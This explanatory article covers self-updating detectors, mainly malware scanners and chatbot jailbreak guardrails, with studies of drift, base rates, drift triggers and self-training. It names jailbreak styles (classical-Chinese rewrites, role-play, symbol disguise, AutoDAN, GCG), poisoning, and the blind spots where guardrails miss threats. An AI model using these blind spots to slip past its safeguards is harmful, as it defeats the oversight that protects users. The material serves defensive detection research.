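# Detectors that retrain themselves on new threats: drift, poisoning and regressions between versions

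## What is a self-updating detector, and where can its loop fail?

A detector is a model or a set of rules that classifies items as harmful or benign. Spam filters classify mail, malware scanners classify files, intrusion detectors classify records of network activity, and newer detectors screen what people type into AI chatbots and what the chatbots answer. All of them go out of date because attackers change their methods and ordinary users change their habits. A self-updating detector is retrained through a repeated cycle called an update loop. In each cycle, software finds new patterns in the traffic, labels them, retrains the detector and deploys the new version, while people step in at a few points or not at all. An everyday example is a mail filter that learns from the "report spam" button.

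One reason to keep a chatbot's detector separate from the model it guards is that a small classifier in front of the model can be updated every week. Retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so its built-in safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks (prompts written to get round that training), as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime*. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which covers safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic expects new jailbreaks to appear and plans to make jailbreaking harder, detect the jailbreaks that work and keep improving the defences. Its fuller report on the same safeguards lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response among the components.

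### One round of the loop

Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, runs an update loop for the chatbot guardrail it sells to businesses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built the loop, describe it step by step in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. The guardrail is a small language model of 1.7 billion parameters that reads a single user request, with or without the chatbot's answer, and marks it harmful or benign.

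Each round begins with software that monitors the traffic. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its average distance from the ten nearest training examples. It keeps conversations whose average distance is greater than that of 99% of the training examples, groups them, and passes a group to people once it has 30 members. This finds misses that are new in content, such as plainly worded requests for help with gambling when the guardrail never trained on that subject. People find most of the misses that are new in form, where a familiar harmful request is disguised, for example by rewriting it in classical Chinese. Sangfor's in-house defenders collect these from customers, internal attack exercises, recent papers and security forums.

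The defenders then label each group of odd conversations as a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. For a confirmed threat, they write a description and attach at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.

From there the software works alone. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half benign, in roughly five hours. Checking the labels and thinning out examples that the current guardrail already handles easily takes another three hours. Retraining takes about six hours on eight data-centre GPUs. The new version must then pass a set of tests, called the release gate, before it replaces the old one. Sangfor's gate uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). The new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its score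 on any earlier threat may fall by no more than 5 points. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back for fresh training data, and one that falls short by less gets about eight hours of corrective training. Once a version passes and goes live, the software recalculates what counts as unfamiliar and resumes monitoring.

The whole round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the loop handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, in which the models that write the examples were weak.

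Loops differ considerably in what triggers retraining. Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, built one for detecting attacks on websites. Their software scores the detector daily against a store of events labelled by security analysts and retrains it when accuracy drops below 90%. Retraining doesn't require anyone to confirm a particular new threat, but the daily score can only reflect attacks that analysts have already labelled.

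### Four forms of update

Retraining is only one way to change a detector, and the choice of method affects how quickly a fix arrives, how easily the operator can reverse it, and how well the detector still detects older threats.

The quickest way to update a detector is to add a rule. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write text-matching patterns from observed jailbreaks. With one example of each type of attack, these rules cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types more than fifteenfold. A rule needs no training run, can be undone by deleting it, and leaves the rest of the detector unchanged. But rules are narrow, and when Peng and colleagues altered the attacks, the rules lost much more of their effect than a retrained detector did.

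If the detector is a language model, an operator can instead add new examples to its prompt. In the version that Peng and colleagues tested, software finds the five stored attacks most similar to the incoming text and shows them to the detector with that text. The model's parameters don't change, so it keeps what it learned before, and stored examples are easy to remove. Ming and colleagues object that stored attacks generalise weakly to variants. But in Peng and colleagues' tests, this method held up better than rules did on altered attacks, perhaps because their store also contained machine-written variants of each attack.

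An operator can also update a detector by training the current model further. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a technique called LoRA to adjust a small share of the detector's parameters whenever a prompt looks unlike the training data. The detector reached its best result against a new attack after a median of two update steps, though the slowest case took 38. Updates of this kind are harder to reverse. The operator can go back to a saved copy, but each version builds on the one before, so removing a bad update from three rounds ago means redoing the two good ones that followed. Training on new material can also overwrite old knowledge. This is called forgetting, and it means a fall in average performance on older data after an update. *AdaptiveGuard* reports little forgetting, with the F1 score on the original kind of prompt varying by only 0.4 points either way over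 the series of updates.

Sangfor's loop uses the slowest method, retraining from scratch each round on the same base model with all the data kept so far. If a round goes wrong, the operator drops its data and returns to the previous version, which Ming and colleagues say leaves "no residue". Because every training run includes every old threat, this form prevents forgetting best of the four, though it doesn't guarantee it. The dataset keeps growing, but Sangfor slows the growth by keeping only 50 to 70% of each new batch.

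An operator can also combine them, with a rule as a stopgap on the first day and a retrained model on the second.

### What drifts

Drift is change over time in the items a detector sees, or in which of them count as harmful. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) organized the competing terms for such changes by which probability changes. Here, x is an item and y is its correct label.

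The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while P(y|x), the chance that a given item is harmful, stays the same. For example, a jailbreak request written in classical Chinese is as harmful as the same request in plain modern Chinese, but the detector was trained on few examples like it.

The share of harmful items, P(y), can change while harmful and benign items each look the same as before. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a mail filter trained on half spam and half legitimate mail, then used where only 10% of messages are spam. Such a filter will label messages as spam too readily.

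The meaning of "harmful" can also change, which changes P(y|x). For example, when a regulator bans a kind of content, text that was previously acceptable becomes a violation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rank this as the hardest of the three. Retaining old data, normally a strength of retraining from scratch, becomes a problem because some of the old labels are now wrong.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues name spam filtering and intrusion detection as fields where an adversary can cause any kind of drift, including the case where P(x) and P(y|x) change together, which they judged impossible to solve as of 2012. Studies of update loops usually assume milder drift. Piet and colleagues, for instance, let the prompts and the harmful share change but keep each prompt's label fixed, so their results do not cover a change of policy. Sangfor's "new in content" threats can come from a change in either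 traffic or policy. Gambling requests, for example, may be new traffic, or old traffic that a bank has only now decided to forbid.

### Two error rates and the base rate

A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. The detection rate is one minus the false negative rate.

Piet and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1% for a jailbreak detector retrained weekly. Suppose a detector with those rates screens 1,000,000 items a day, of which 100 are harmful. On average, it would catch 99.7 of the harmful items and falsely flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,100 alarms would be real.

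In general, if h is the harmful share of traffic, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is hd / (hd + (1 − h)f). When h is tiny, f decides nearly everything. A perfect detection rate would lift the 9.07% in this example to 9.09%. Changing the false positive rate does far more:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
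|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100.

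If the detector blocks items instead of alerting an analyst, each false alarm affects a customer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic (3,800 requests per million) and added 23% to computing costs, and that this limited its use.

By the same arithmetic, test scores depend on the share of harmful items in the test data. The dataset that Piet and colleagues assembled holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, so about one item in six is harmful. On that mix, 99.5% of the example detector's alarms would be real and its F1 score would be 0.996. On the traffic with 100 harmful items in a million, the same detector has an F1 score of about 0.17. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision misleads when the test data contain too many harmful items,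 and advises stating false positives against the volume of benign traffic. A release gate that requires an F1 score of 95 therefore means little unless the mix is known. Sangfor's guardrail scored 98.6 on its gambling test while flagging 1.5% of the benign items there. At that rate, a million benign items would produce 15,000 false alarms, though ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify.

### Where the loop breaks

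Three failures recur in loops of this kind, and they enter at different steps.

A self-updating detector can first fall behind while monitoring and searching for misses, because a miss that nobody finds can't trigger an update. When Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation written as ordinary text, its test for unfamiliar prompts flagged none of it, so the detector never updated. The hours between finding a miss and releasing the updated detector add to the delay.

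The detector can learn from bad samples if they get through when the loop labels samples and builds the training data. Some bad samples contain honest mistakes. An attacker may plant others to damage the next version, which is called poisoning. Ming and colleagues could have let rounds start automatically, but they deliberately kept human confirmation to keep the evidence clean.

A detector can lose old detections during retraining, and the loss reaches users if the tests before release miss it. An update can raise the average score and still produce negative flips, which are items that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Even a gate that checks each old threat can allow small losses. Sangfor's gate compares each new version only with the previous one, so losses of a few points could in principle add up over several rounds. In practice, the score on classical-Chinese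 jailbreaks fell by less than half a point over five further updates.

Faster updating helps a detector keep up with new threats, and Sangfor cut its update time from as much as 90 hours to 16. But it also gives bad samples more chances to get in and leaves people less time to check them. Sangfor's loop uses two hours of human work for about 4,000 machine-written examples. Each new version can also perform worse on older threats. Alboushy and colleagues measured this loss in a detector that scored 0.905 on the three types of web attack it had trained on and 0.465 on three new types. Retraining on old and new data together raised the score across all six types from 0.596 to 0.811, but lowered the score on the original three to 0.817. These scores are averages over attack types, so part of the fall may come from attacks that the detector still flagged but labelled as the wrong type.

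## How fast do detectors fall behind, and how does a loop notice?

Most measurements of how fast detectors go out of date come from malware research, where large public collections of files with known dates are available. Researchers train a detector on old files, then test it on newer ones without updating it. The result depends heavily on how they divide the files between training and testing, and many earlier studies divided them in a way that hid the decline.

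### Why random test splits flatter a detector

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the data, train on one part and test on the rest. With malware, shuffling means the detector trains on some samples that are newer than the ones it is tested on. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, and a shuffled training set will probably contain at least one member of every family in the test set. In real use, new families keep appearing that the detector has not trained on.

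Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They tested two well-known detectors: DREBIN, which uses features such as an app's permissions, and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another. On shuffled data, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

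A high share of malware in the data can hide the decline altogether. The MaMaDroid paper reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share to 90% in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when tested on apps newer than its training data. With so few benign apps in the test, a detector can flag nearly everything and still get a high F1 score.

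They proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Within each test period, the harmful and benign items must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier can learn to separate old apps from new ones, for instance by noticing system functions that did not exist when the malware was written.
- The harmful share of the test data must match the share in real use.

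They also proposed a single number for a detector's performance as it ages, the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods, then

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2.

Suppose a detector's F1 score over four months is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the AUT is 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT, so an operator deciding how often to retrain also needs the monthly curve. Pendlebury and colleagues found that a deep-learning detector had a higher AUT than DREBIN over 24 months (0.64 against 0.58), but DREBIN was better for the first few months. A loop that retrains every month might therefore do better with DREBIN.

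Even these time-ordered scores may overstate how well detectors perform, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus engines flagged. Those apps made up about 13% of the collection they drew on and are probably among the harder ones to classify.

### How fast malware detectors decay

In *McNdroid*, the longest recent series, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained detectors on the 2013 apps alone and tested them on later years. One detector, built from decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.916 on apps from 2014, 0.403 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and an average of 0.357 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Most of the loss therefore came within about four years, though the later scores vary widely from year to year.

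The chance that the detector ranks a random malicious app above a random benign one fell much less than F1, from 98% in 2014 to 84% in 2018–2025. Some of the fall in F1 may therefore come from a cut-off that no longer suits the scores. An operator with some recent labels can move the cut-off without retraining.

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-tree detector on Windows files that had appeared by September 2019 and tested it on each of the following twelve months. Its F1 score started at 0.975, held up for about eight months, then dropped sharply and ended at 0.91. More than half of their files are malware, which breaks the third *TESSERACT* rule, but the detector flagged only about 0.1% of benign files, so a realistic mix would lower its F1 score by less than 0.01.

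New families explain only part of that drop. In September 2020, 15% of the malware came from families that were absent from the training data, and the detector missed 27% of it. But it also missed 15% of the malware from families it had trained on, compared with under 5% in each of the first nine months. Because these known families made up the other 85% of the malware, they account for about three quarters of the misses. A loop that looks only for new families would overlook most of the drop.

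Kamol and colleagues compared each year's Android apps with those of 2013 and found that benign apps had drifted further than malware, above all in how their functions call one another. They suggest that changes in Android's programming interfaces and in development practice are the likely cause. A loop that gathers new attacks but keeps its old benign examples therefore trains on an outdated sample of benign software.

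The choice of features affects the rate of decay. Saul and colleagues had a language model write detection rules from records of what each program did in an isolated test environment. These rules, with the language model deciding unclear cases, missed between 3% and 7% of known-family malware each month, with no upward trend. Malware authors can change how a file looks more easily than what the program has to do. The language model is newer than the 2019 and 2020 files, so its training data might have included some of them. To check for this, Saul and colleagues built new rules from 2026 malware, and these caught 93.9% of other 2026 malware, compared with 94.2% on the old data. That makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the high detection rate, but it doesn't test how the rules age, because the training and test files come from the same year.

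Much of the evidence on chatbot guardrails concerns new attack methods rather than decline over time. Yang and colleagues, who built AdaptiveGuard, found that the success rate of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, fell as low as 12% against jailbreaks absent from its training data. A guardrail can fail that badly on the day an attack first appears. Jailbreaks also change gradually, so Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week.

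### Scoring unfamiliar items without labels

All these studies used labels that a live loop does not yet have. Without them, a loop can still look for items that differ from its training data, and several systems do this with different scoring methods.

*CADE*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, looks for individual items that have drifted. It trains a neural network to compress each item into a short list of numbers. The training pulls items of the same class together, pushes different classes apart, and requires that the network can rebuild each item from its list. Each class then has a centroid, the average position of its training items.

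CADE measures a new item's distance d from a class's centroid and compares it with m, the median distance for that class's training items. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) gives the score as |d − m| / (b × m), where b is a fixed constant. CADE computes this score for every class and keeps the lowest, so an item counts as drifting only if it is unusual for every class.

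In an example where b is 1, the median distance is 2 for benign files and 3 for malware. A new file lies 10 from the benign centroid and 12 from the malware centroid. Its scores are (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 and (12 − 3) / 3 = 3, so its drift score is 3, the lower of the two. A file that lies 2.5 from the benign centroid scores 0.25 for that class, so its drift score is at most 0.25.

*DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) argues that because CADE's network is separate from the detector, it can flag changes that don't affect the detector's verdicts and miss changes that do. The paper's system also compresses and rebuilds each item, but it then checks whether the detector gives the original and the rebuilt copy similar verdicts. On two malware datasets, it separated drifting items from familiar ones better than CADE and two other methods, by 11.5 to 13.6% on average.

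Transcendent, the system in *Transcending Transcend* (2020), checks how well a file fits the class the detector assigned it. It calculates a p-value, the share of that class's training items that fit the class as badly as the new file or worse. For a file labeled as malware, if 20 of 1,000 malware training files fit as badly or worse, the p-value is 0.02.

A low p-value for the assigned class suggests drift. A high p-value for the other class is also a warning, because the file would fit there too. Multiplying the first p-value by one minus the second combines the two signs, and a low product means more drift:

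| File that the detector labels as malware | p-value for malware | p-value for benign | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical malware | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.594 |
| Resembles both classes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 |
| Resembles neither class | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

An operator can withhold the verdict on low-scoring files and send them to analysts. Pendlebury and colleagues tested a simpler rule that withheld verdicts when the detector's confidence was low. Over two years, it set aside 10,283 of about 72,000 apps for the DREBIN detector and raised the AUT on the remainder from 0.577 to 0.717. For MaMaDroid, it set aside 3,595 apps, and the AUT fell from 0.317 to 0.280. Withholding verdicts helps only if a detector is less confident when it is wrong.

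Sangfor's monitoring software needs neither classes nor verdicts. It compares the meaning of a conversation with the training data through cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The novelty score of a conversation x is

s(x) = the average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 training examples nearest to x.

If five of those examples have a similarity of 0.9 and five have 0.8, the score is 0.15. A request on a subject missing from the training data might have a similarity of only 0.6 to all ten, which gives a score of 0.40.

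If the threshold, which 99% of the training examples fall below, is 0.30, the software keeps the second conversation and drops the first. If live traffic resembles the training data, about 1% of it, or 10,000 conversations in every million, will also exceed the threshold. Requiring groups of 30, as Ming and colleagues do, keeps scattered oddities away from reviewers. However, a threat that appears in only 29 conversations also goes unreviewed, as does one whose wording varies so much that its conversations are never grouped together.

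### When a new threat looks ordinary

AdaptiveGuard updates itself when a test flags prompts as unfamiliar. This test worked well on the attacks its developers had in mind. Yang and colleagues report that it flagged 96% of jailbreak prompts generated with ten methods. Many of those methods disguise a request, which makes the text look strange.

Ming and colleagues then ran AdaptiveGuard on the six new threats they had used to test Sangfor's loop. Three were new in form and three in content.

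| New threat | Did AdaptiveGuard's trigger fire? | F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | No | 18.8 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | No | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | Yes | 86.4 |
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | Yes | 93.6 |
| Requests framed as role-play | Yes | 94.5 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | Yes | 92.5 |

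AdaptiveGuard already caught much of the second kind of misinformation, scoring 70.1 without any update. Its trigger has a blind spot for harmful text that closely resembles ordinary text, but not for every new subject, since it did fire on gambling.

The comparison probably overstates AdaptiveGuard's performance on the threats it detected. Its trigger marked only 20 to 60% of those examples as unusual, but Ming and colleagues trained AdaptiveGuard on the whole batch to give it the best chance. On the other hand, they were testing a competitor to their own system.

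Sangfor's novelty score relies on meaning rather than surface form, so it should find some threats that AdaptiveGuard misses. But a false claim about a border can be very close in meaning to a true one, and if the training data contains the true one, the false one will score as familiar. Ming and colleagues write that new harm categories are found mainly through customers, and that new jailbreak techniques vary too much for reliable automatic detection.

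### Other ways to find misses

Customers find misses that matter to them, including some that no general test would cover. Sangfor learned from a bank's complaint that its guardrail was letting gambling requests through. But customers can only report a miss after it has happened, and only if they notice it.

Red teams, who attack the system on its operator's behalf, can find a weakness before anyone exploits it. But they can try only the attacks they think of, and staff can act on only a limited number of findings. Before Sangfor had an automated loop, its staff could handle three or four new threats a month.

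An operator can also check the chatbot's answers after the fact. This helps against disguised requests, because a harmful answer in plain language is easy to recognise even if the request was written in symbols. A checker that runs offline can also be larger and slower than one that delays every reply. But the checker needs to recognise the harm. Ming and colleagues make this objection to Lattice, an adaptive guardrail that uses an outside classifier to find gaps. An attack that both classifiers miss goes undetected. Misinformation that reads like ordinary text could get past an output checker as easily as it got past AdaptiveGuard.

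### Labels are scarce

Active learning means choosing which few items people should label before the next retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues tested the commonest version, which picks the items that the detector is least certain about. They retrained both detectors every month for two years:

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
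| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

For DREBIN, labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half of the gain from labelling all of them, and labelling 25% gave the full gain. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 5% of each month's apps would take about two days, and labelling all of them would take more than 37.

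The table also shows that fresh labels don't fully restore a detector's performance. Even with every app labelled each month, DREBIN's AUT was still well below the 0.91 it scored on shuffled data. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), also reports that classifiers may perform unevenly over time even with retraining.

Researchers disagree about how much the method of choosing samples for retraining matters. Saul and colleagues retrained their Windows detector each month with a random 1% of the previous month's files, which raised its average F1 score from 0.966 to 0.978. They note that earlier work on the same collection found random choice about as good as more complex methods. In Kamol and colleagues' Android tests, the method made a large difference. With 400 labels a month, an active-learning method by Chen, Ding and Wagner scored 0.705 on apps from 2018 to 2025, while CADE scored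 0.206.

The difference has two plausible explanations. The Android test lasted more than a decade and the Windows test one year, so poor sample choices had far longer to harm the Android results. Chen, Ding and Wagner's method also takes the detector's uncertainty into account, while CADE works independently of the detector, as He and colleagues point out. The two methods train different classifiers as well, so the gap isn't purely due to sample choice.

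The number of samples analysts can examine matters too. He and colleagues let analysts correct both a sample's label and DREAM's description of what the sample does. Compared with ordinary retraining, this raised the F1 score by 168% when analysts examined 10 samples, but by only 6% when they examined 100.

Unlike any novelty score, random labelling can pick up threats that look ordinary, but only if they are common. If 100 items in a million are harmful, a random sample of 400 contains 0.04 harmful items on average, so only about one sample in 25 would include any. Random labelling can therefore work for malware that makes up a tenth of all apps, but it is close to useless for rare jailbreaks.

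### Labels are late

Even a loop with a large labelling budget has to wait for settled labels, because antivirus engines revise their verdicts on new files. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that the engines' combined verdicts settle only after about a year, which is why the researchers ended their own dataset in 2016. Saul and colleagues' detector fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in the same length of time, so an operator who waited for settled labels would learn of the decline a year late.

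An operator who doesn't wait risks training on wrong labels, because some files that look benign at first turn out to be malware. These files are likely to include the new threats that the update should have covered.

Delayed labels also weaken the most direct test for drift, which is to watch the detector's error rate. Alboushy and colleagues' loop relies on this test, because it retrains when accuracy drops. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), such tests are the most common but have limited use for malware, because they need true labels immediately.

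### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

A loop can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for a sign of drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They sorted 23,190 Android malware samples from five families by date, divided each family into batches of 50 and trained classifiers to tell the families apart.

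Their best trigger uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the items in a batch without needing labels. The software divides the number of items outside the boundary by the number inside, then does the same for the next batch using the same boundary. If 5 of 50 items fall outside in the first batch, the ratio is 5 / 45, or 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 fall outside, it is 15 / 35, or 0.43. When the ratio changes by more than a set amount, the classifier retrains.

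A small neural network that was never retrained had an average accuracy of 0.825. Retraining it on every batch raised this to 0.967. Retraining it only when the trigger fired gave 0.949 and required about 65% fewer retrainings. If analysts label samples only when a retraining is due, the trigger saves their time as well as computing time.

The experiment tested both methods under favorable conditions. Each retraining used 30 samples from a batch, and the test used the other 20 from the same batch, so correct labels were in effect available immediately. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the classifiers on the test data, because the batches were too small to set aside separate tuning data, and they describe the results as an upper bound. The experiment included no benign apps, so it provides no false positive rate. The results suggest that a trigger can replace much routine retraining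 when labels arrive quickly, but the experiment did not test late labels.

A trigger can also miss slow change. Another test in the same study compares each batch only with the one before it, so traffic that changes a little each time could pass every comparison and still end up far from the classifier's training data. Retraining on a fixed schedule protects against this. An operator can use both, with a trigger for sudden changes and monthly retraining for the rest.

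### Drift without errors, and errors without drift

Every label-free trigger assumes that unfamiliar inputs lead to mistakes, which is often true but not always. In Kamol and colleagues' data, apps grew less like those of 2013 over time, yet the best decision-tree detector that combined several kinds of features scored higher on 2018 to 2025 (0.479) than on 2016 and 2017 (0.397). Berruz Chungata and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy with their one-class trigger than with a standard statistical test for changes in data. They suggest that the standard test may react to changes that don't affect the classifier.

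Errors can also rise without visible drift, when the correct labels change but the items don't. A test that looks only at inputs can miss this kind of change. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) reserves the term "concept drift" for changes in how items relate to their labels, while Berruz Chungata and colleagues use it for any change in the data.

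CADE's distance, Transcendent's p-values and Sangfor's novelty score are all computed from the new item and things fixed at the last training. If the mix of incoming items stays the same, the distribution of scores will too, even if the correct labels have changed. For example, if a bank forbids a subject that its customers have always asked about, no trigger will fire, and the guardrail will let those requests through until someone at the bank reports the new policy.

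## Can a detector safely learn from its own labels?

Self-training means retraining a detector on labels it assigned itself. After the first round it needs no analysts, so the operator doesn't have to pay or wait for labels. Self-training worked as well as training on human labels for one set of jailbreaks, but it has left some malware detectors worse than if nobody had updated them.

### How self-training works

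A typical loop has five steps:

1. People label a first batch of items, and the operator trains the detector on it.
2. The detector gives each of the next week's items a probability of being harmful.
3. Software turns the probabilities into labels. It might label items above 0.95 harmful and items below 0.05 benign, and ignore the rest.
4. The operator retrains the detector on the old and new labels together.
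5. The new version labels the following week's items, and the cycle repeats.

It isn't obvious that a detector can learn anything when it produces every new label itself. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) explain how it can, using the margin, which is the empty space between the two classes.

Suppose a detector reduces each item to one number. Benign items lie between 0 and 4, harmful items lie between 6 and 10, and the detector flags everything above 5. Over a week, every item drifts up by 0.8. Benign items now reach 4.8 and harmful ones start at 6.8, so the old cut-off still labels every item correctly. Retraining on those labels moves the cut-off to 5.8, the middle of the new gap. After ten such weeks, benign items lie between 8 and 12 and the cut-off is 13. The retrained detector still makes no mistakes, while one that kept the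 cut-off at 5 would flag every benign item.

If the same drift came in a single week, the old cut-off would label everything harmful, and retraining on those labels would not help. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern with a classifier trained to tell male from female students in school photographs from 1905 to 1935. On photographs from 1969 to 1973, it scored 75% with no update and 77% after self-training on the newest photographs alone. Self-training on the years in between, in order, raised the score to 84%.

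When a detector retrains on its own labels, the operator has to limit how closely the new version can fit them (regularisation) and make each label a plain yes or no. Without regularisation, the new version can simply reproduce the old one, which already agrees with all of its own labels. If the labels are probabilities, such as 0.8, the old version again fits them perfectly and nothing changes. On images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated, accuracy was 84% with both measures, 46% without regularisation and 44% with probabilities as labels.

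Self-training can also fail when the mix of data changes slowly but the new examples differ sharply from the old ones. In another test, Kumar and colleagues slowly replaced upright digits with digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees, with no angles in between. Self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, barely better than the 33.0% from adapting to the turned digits directly. A new type of jailbreak that makes up a slowly growing share of traffic is similar, because no intermediate examples connect it to the old attacks.

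### What a confidence threshold does

Detectors usually have a higher error rate on items they score with low confidence, so leaving those items out of the training data makes the labels more accurate. Suppose a detector is right about 99.9% of the 9,000 items it scores with high confidence and 90% of the 1,000 it scores with low confidence. Training on all 10,000 would add 109 wrong labels, compared with 9 from training on the high-confidence items alone.

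A confidence threshold tends to discard the items that have drifted most. If it is very strict, the detector trains only on new items that resemble its old data. A threshold also can't remove confident mistakes. For example, the detector may assign a very low probability of harm to a jailbreak that looks like an ordinary question.

Training only on uncertain items works badly. Piet and colleagues tried this with their jailbreak detector to save computing time. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained on every prompt, 97.8% when retrained on the half it was least certain about, and 96.8% when retrained on the tenth it was least certain about. A detector that they never retrained caught 98.0%.

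### A jailbreak detector that matched human labels

Piet and colleagues' dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, covers February to December 2023. Its benign prompts are real requests to a public chatbot service. Of its 3,900 jailbreaks, 900 come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 are simulated traffic, based on 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates and added a harmful request to each. They chose at random between two rules for drawing the templates. One favoured templates with many votes, as a novice might, and the other favoured those whose votes were rising fast.

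Piet and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of data, using correct labels. Without updates, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. In the self-training version, they used each week's detector to label all of the following week's prompts, then retrained it on everything collected so far.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one caught 99.7%, which reduced the misses from 42 to 3 per 1,000 jailbreaks. A detector retrained with correct labels for every prompt also caught 99.7%, so human labels would not have improved the detection rate.

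The result depended on a good start and on retraining the whole model. These are detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Set-up | Never retrained | Self-labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
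| Smaller language model | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Only a final classification layer retrained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In three of the five set-ups, self-training did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. The small losses may be due to chance, because Piet and colleagues ran all but the first set-up only once, and the fixed detector's score in the main experiment had a margin of error of 2 points. The gap between self-training and training on correct labels is more consistent. With correct labels, every set-up reached at least 99.7%, so the weaker results come from bad labels rather than from models that couldn't learn the task.

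The test was also easier than real use. Piet and colleagues attribute their success to the slow drift. The simulated jailbreaks repeat each template about 40 times on average, so a detector that caught a template early would have had many chances to learn it. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who could test prompts against it would look for attacks it scores as clearly benign, and the loop would then store those as benign examples.

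Piet and colleagues tested sudden change with two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from the dataset. The self-trained detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that got a harmful answer and 14% of the GCG prompts that did. Such a detector would label most of these attacks as benign.

They also built a separate monitor that judges prompts by their effects. When the chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and sends them to a small chatbot. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the monitor flags the text as a jailbreak.

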